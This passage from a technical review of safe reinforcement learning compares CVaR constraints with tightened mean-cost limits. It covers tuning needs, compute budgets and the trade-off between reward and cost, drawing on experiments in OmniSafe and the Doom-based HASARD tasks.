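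All of these experiments maximised the CVaR of the return. None had a separate safety cost, a limit or a multiplier, so it is unknown how well the methods work with constraints. A percentile critic could learn costs in the same way, but changes in the multiplier λ would keep shifting the policy, and the critic would have to adjust each time. Luo and Delage removed PPO's clipping to make the comparison fair. They leave open whether their updates always converge on the best policy.

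Distributional critics have been tested more widely with constraints, but the results are mixed. CVaR-CPO, which uses one, had fewer violations than CPPO. Hou and colleagues tested a version of PPO whose cost critic predicts 32 percentiles. Its CVaR was higher than CPPO's on four of their five tasks and almost the same on the fifth, so a distributional critic doesn't guarantee lower tail costs.

### What has to be tuned

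A CVaR method adds a tail mass α and either a threshold with its own step size or a distributional critic. The safety requirement may determine α, but the user has to choose the rest, as well as a batch size large enough to estimate the tail and multiplier settings that work with noisy estimates of the constraint violation.

CPPO can take a lot of tuning. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 combinations of multiplier settings on each task, with two seeds each on EcoAnt and PointGoal and five on IcyLake, for a total of 108 runs. They then extended the search and repeated the leading candidates with 30 seeds. The best proportional gain, which sets how strongly the multiplier λ reacts to the current violation, was 600 on EcoAnt, 60 on PointGoal and 15 on IcyLake. On EcoAnt, raising the gain helped up to 600, but the violation rate there was still about twice the target. Gains of 1,200 or more destabilised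 training and made the return collapse.

CVaR-CPO needed much less tuning. It used CPO's default trust-region settings on every task without searching for better ones, and its distributional critic was a small network with two layers of 64 units. Its failure on EcoAnt shows that the defaults aren't always enough.

Tightening adds only one number, d', but the right value depends on the task. As reported earlier, SAC-Lagrangian's ratio of CVaR to mean cost ranged from 1.4 on Hopper to 9.5 on PointPush1. If those ratios stayed the same as costs fell, a CVaR of 25 would require a mean of about 18 on Hopper and 2.6 on PointPush1. A limit that works on one task could therefore be far too loose or too strict on another, or on the same task if the hazards change. A CVaR limit of 25 means the same thing on every task, but the settings needed to reach it may differ. The fixed multipliers that Tetteh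 and Fleming chose for OQ-SAC differed by a factor of 500 between tasks. They attributed this to the smaller rewards and costs in navigation.

Mean-cost methods have multiplier settings too. BCPPO, the mean-cost method by Hou and colleagues, stops adding up past violations while λ is at its maximum or minimum. When they switched this off, average CVaR on Button1 rose from 0.41 to 0.67 at the same limit. The results overlapped between seeds, but such settings are worth checking before concluding that a mean-cost constraint can't control the tail.

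### A small compute budget

A rough estimate shows when each approach needs fewer training steps. Suppose every training run takes ten million steps, and the designer wants five final policies from new seeds. A designer who tightens the limit tries four limits with three seeds each, then trains the final policies. A designer who uses CVaR either trusts the default settings or tries 12 combinations of settings with two seeds each. In one row, the number of updates stays fixed and the batches are 3.7 times as large, which is enough to estimate CVaR as precisely as the mean if costs are normally distributed.

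The hours come from a speed test in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of safety tasks built on the video game Doom. On the test machine, PPO-Lagrangian ran at 180 steps per second on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe.

| Approach | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened limit, four values tried | 17 | 10 million | 170 million | 262 |
| CVaR, default settings | 5 | 10 million | 50 million | 77 |
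| CVaR, default settings, larger batches | 5 | 37 million | 185 million | 285 |
| CVaR, 12 combinations tried | 29 | 10 million | 290 million | 448 |

Checking each policy on 300 episodes adds only about 3% to the total for tightening, so training accounts for nearly all of it. A CVaR method that works with its default settings and ordinary batches has by far the lowest total. If it needs larger batches, its total is slightly higher than tightening's, and if it needs as much tuning as CPPO, its total is considerably higher. The budget assumes that the mean-cost method's settings already work, which may be optimistic.

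The designer can shorten the search for d' by using the ratio of CVaR to mean. For example, if a policy trained at 25 has a mean of 24 and a CVaR of 60, its ratio is 2.5, and a limit of 10 is a sensible next guess. The ratio will change as the policy gets safer, so the guess may need correcting. But trying two limits instead of four would save 60 million steps, or about 93 hours.

HASARD, a faster simulator, ran at about 54,000 steps per second on the same machine, and a training run of 500 million steps took about two hours. At that speed a designer can test many cost limits and many CVaR settings, so the choice between the approaches depends on which keeps more return.

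### What a lower limit costs in return

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a higher and a lower cost limit on the easiest level of all six HASARD tasks. The agents kept to their limits. Lower limits reduced the reward, and in some tasks the reduction was far from proportional to the change in the limit.

PPO trained with a fixed penalty for each unit of cost produces a similar trade-off between reward and cost. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items from platforms surrounded by lava. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and avoids harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets while trying not to hit bystanders. Each table cell gives the reward, then the mean cost.

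| Penalty weight | Volcanic Venture | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128.6 / 92.2 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 109.6 / 41.3 |
| 0.5 | 42.3 / 19.1 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 86.7 / 33.2 |
| 1 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 64.8 / 24.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 30.4 / 8.6 |

How much reward an agent loses when its mean cost is reduced depends heavily on the task. In Volcanic Venture, cutting the mean cost from 6.0 to 2.1 reduced the reward by about a third. In Remedy Rush, cutting it from 23.1 to 6.0 reduced the reward by two-thirds, and a penalty of 2 made the agent abandon the task entirely. A CVaR constraint has the most potential in tasks like Remedy Rush, where lowering the mean cost that far leaves little reward. The experiments don't include CVaR, so they can't show how much of the reward it would preserve.

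Part of the lost reward comes from training rather than from the task. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to climb down a cave without hurting itself, PPO without a constraint earned 243 at a cost of 476, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 147 at a cost of 45. PPO with a fixed penalty earned 238 at a cost of 0.7, so a much safer policy with a higher reward was available within PPO-Lagrangian's limit, but its training didn't find it. A version of PPO whose multiplier also reacts to the size and direction of the latest violation earned 232 at a cost of 44, so a better way of updating the multiplier recovered most of the lost reward without changing the constraint.

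A human player also did better than the agents on most tasks. In Armament Burden, which involves carrying weapons back to a base without exceeding a weight limit, the player earned 18.6 at a cost of 43 over ten episodes. The best agent within the cost limit earned 9.0 at a cost of 50. The player had more controls and sometimes threw away heavy weapons far from the base, which none of the agents learned to do.

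Tomilin and colleagues tried the tightest possible limit, zero, and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing on five of the six tasks. They also changed the tasks so that one violation could end the episode or wipe out the agent's progress, which makes it unclear how much of the failure came from the limit itself. They suggest lowering the limit gradually during training, but they didn't test this. A gradual schedule could also reduce the training needed to search for d', because training at each new limit would start from a trained policy instead of from scratch.
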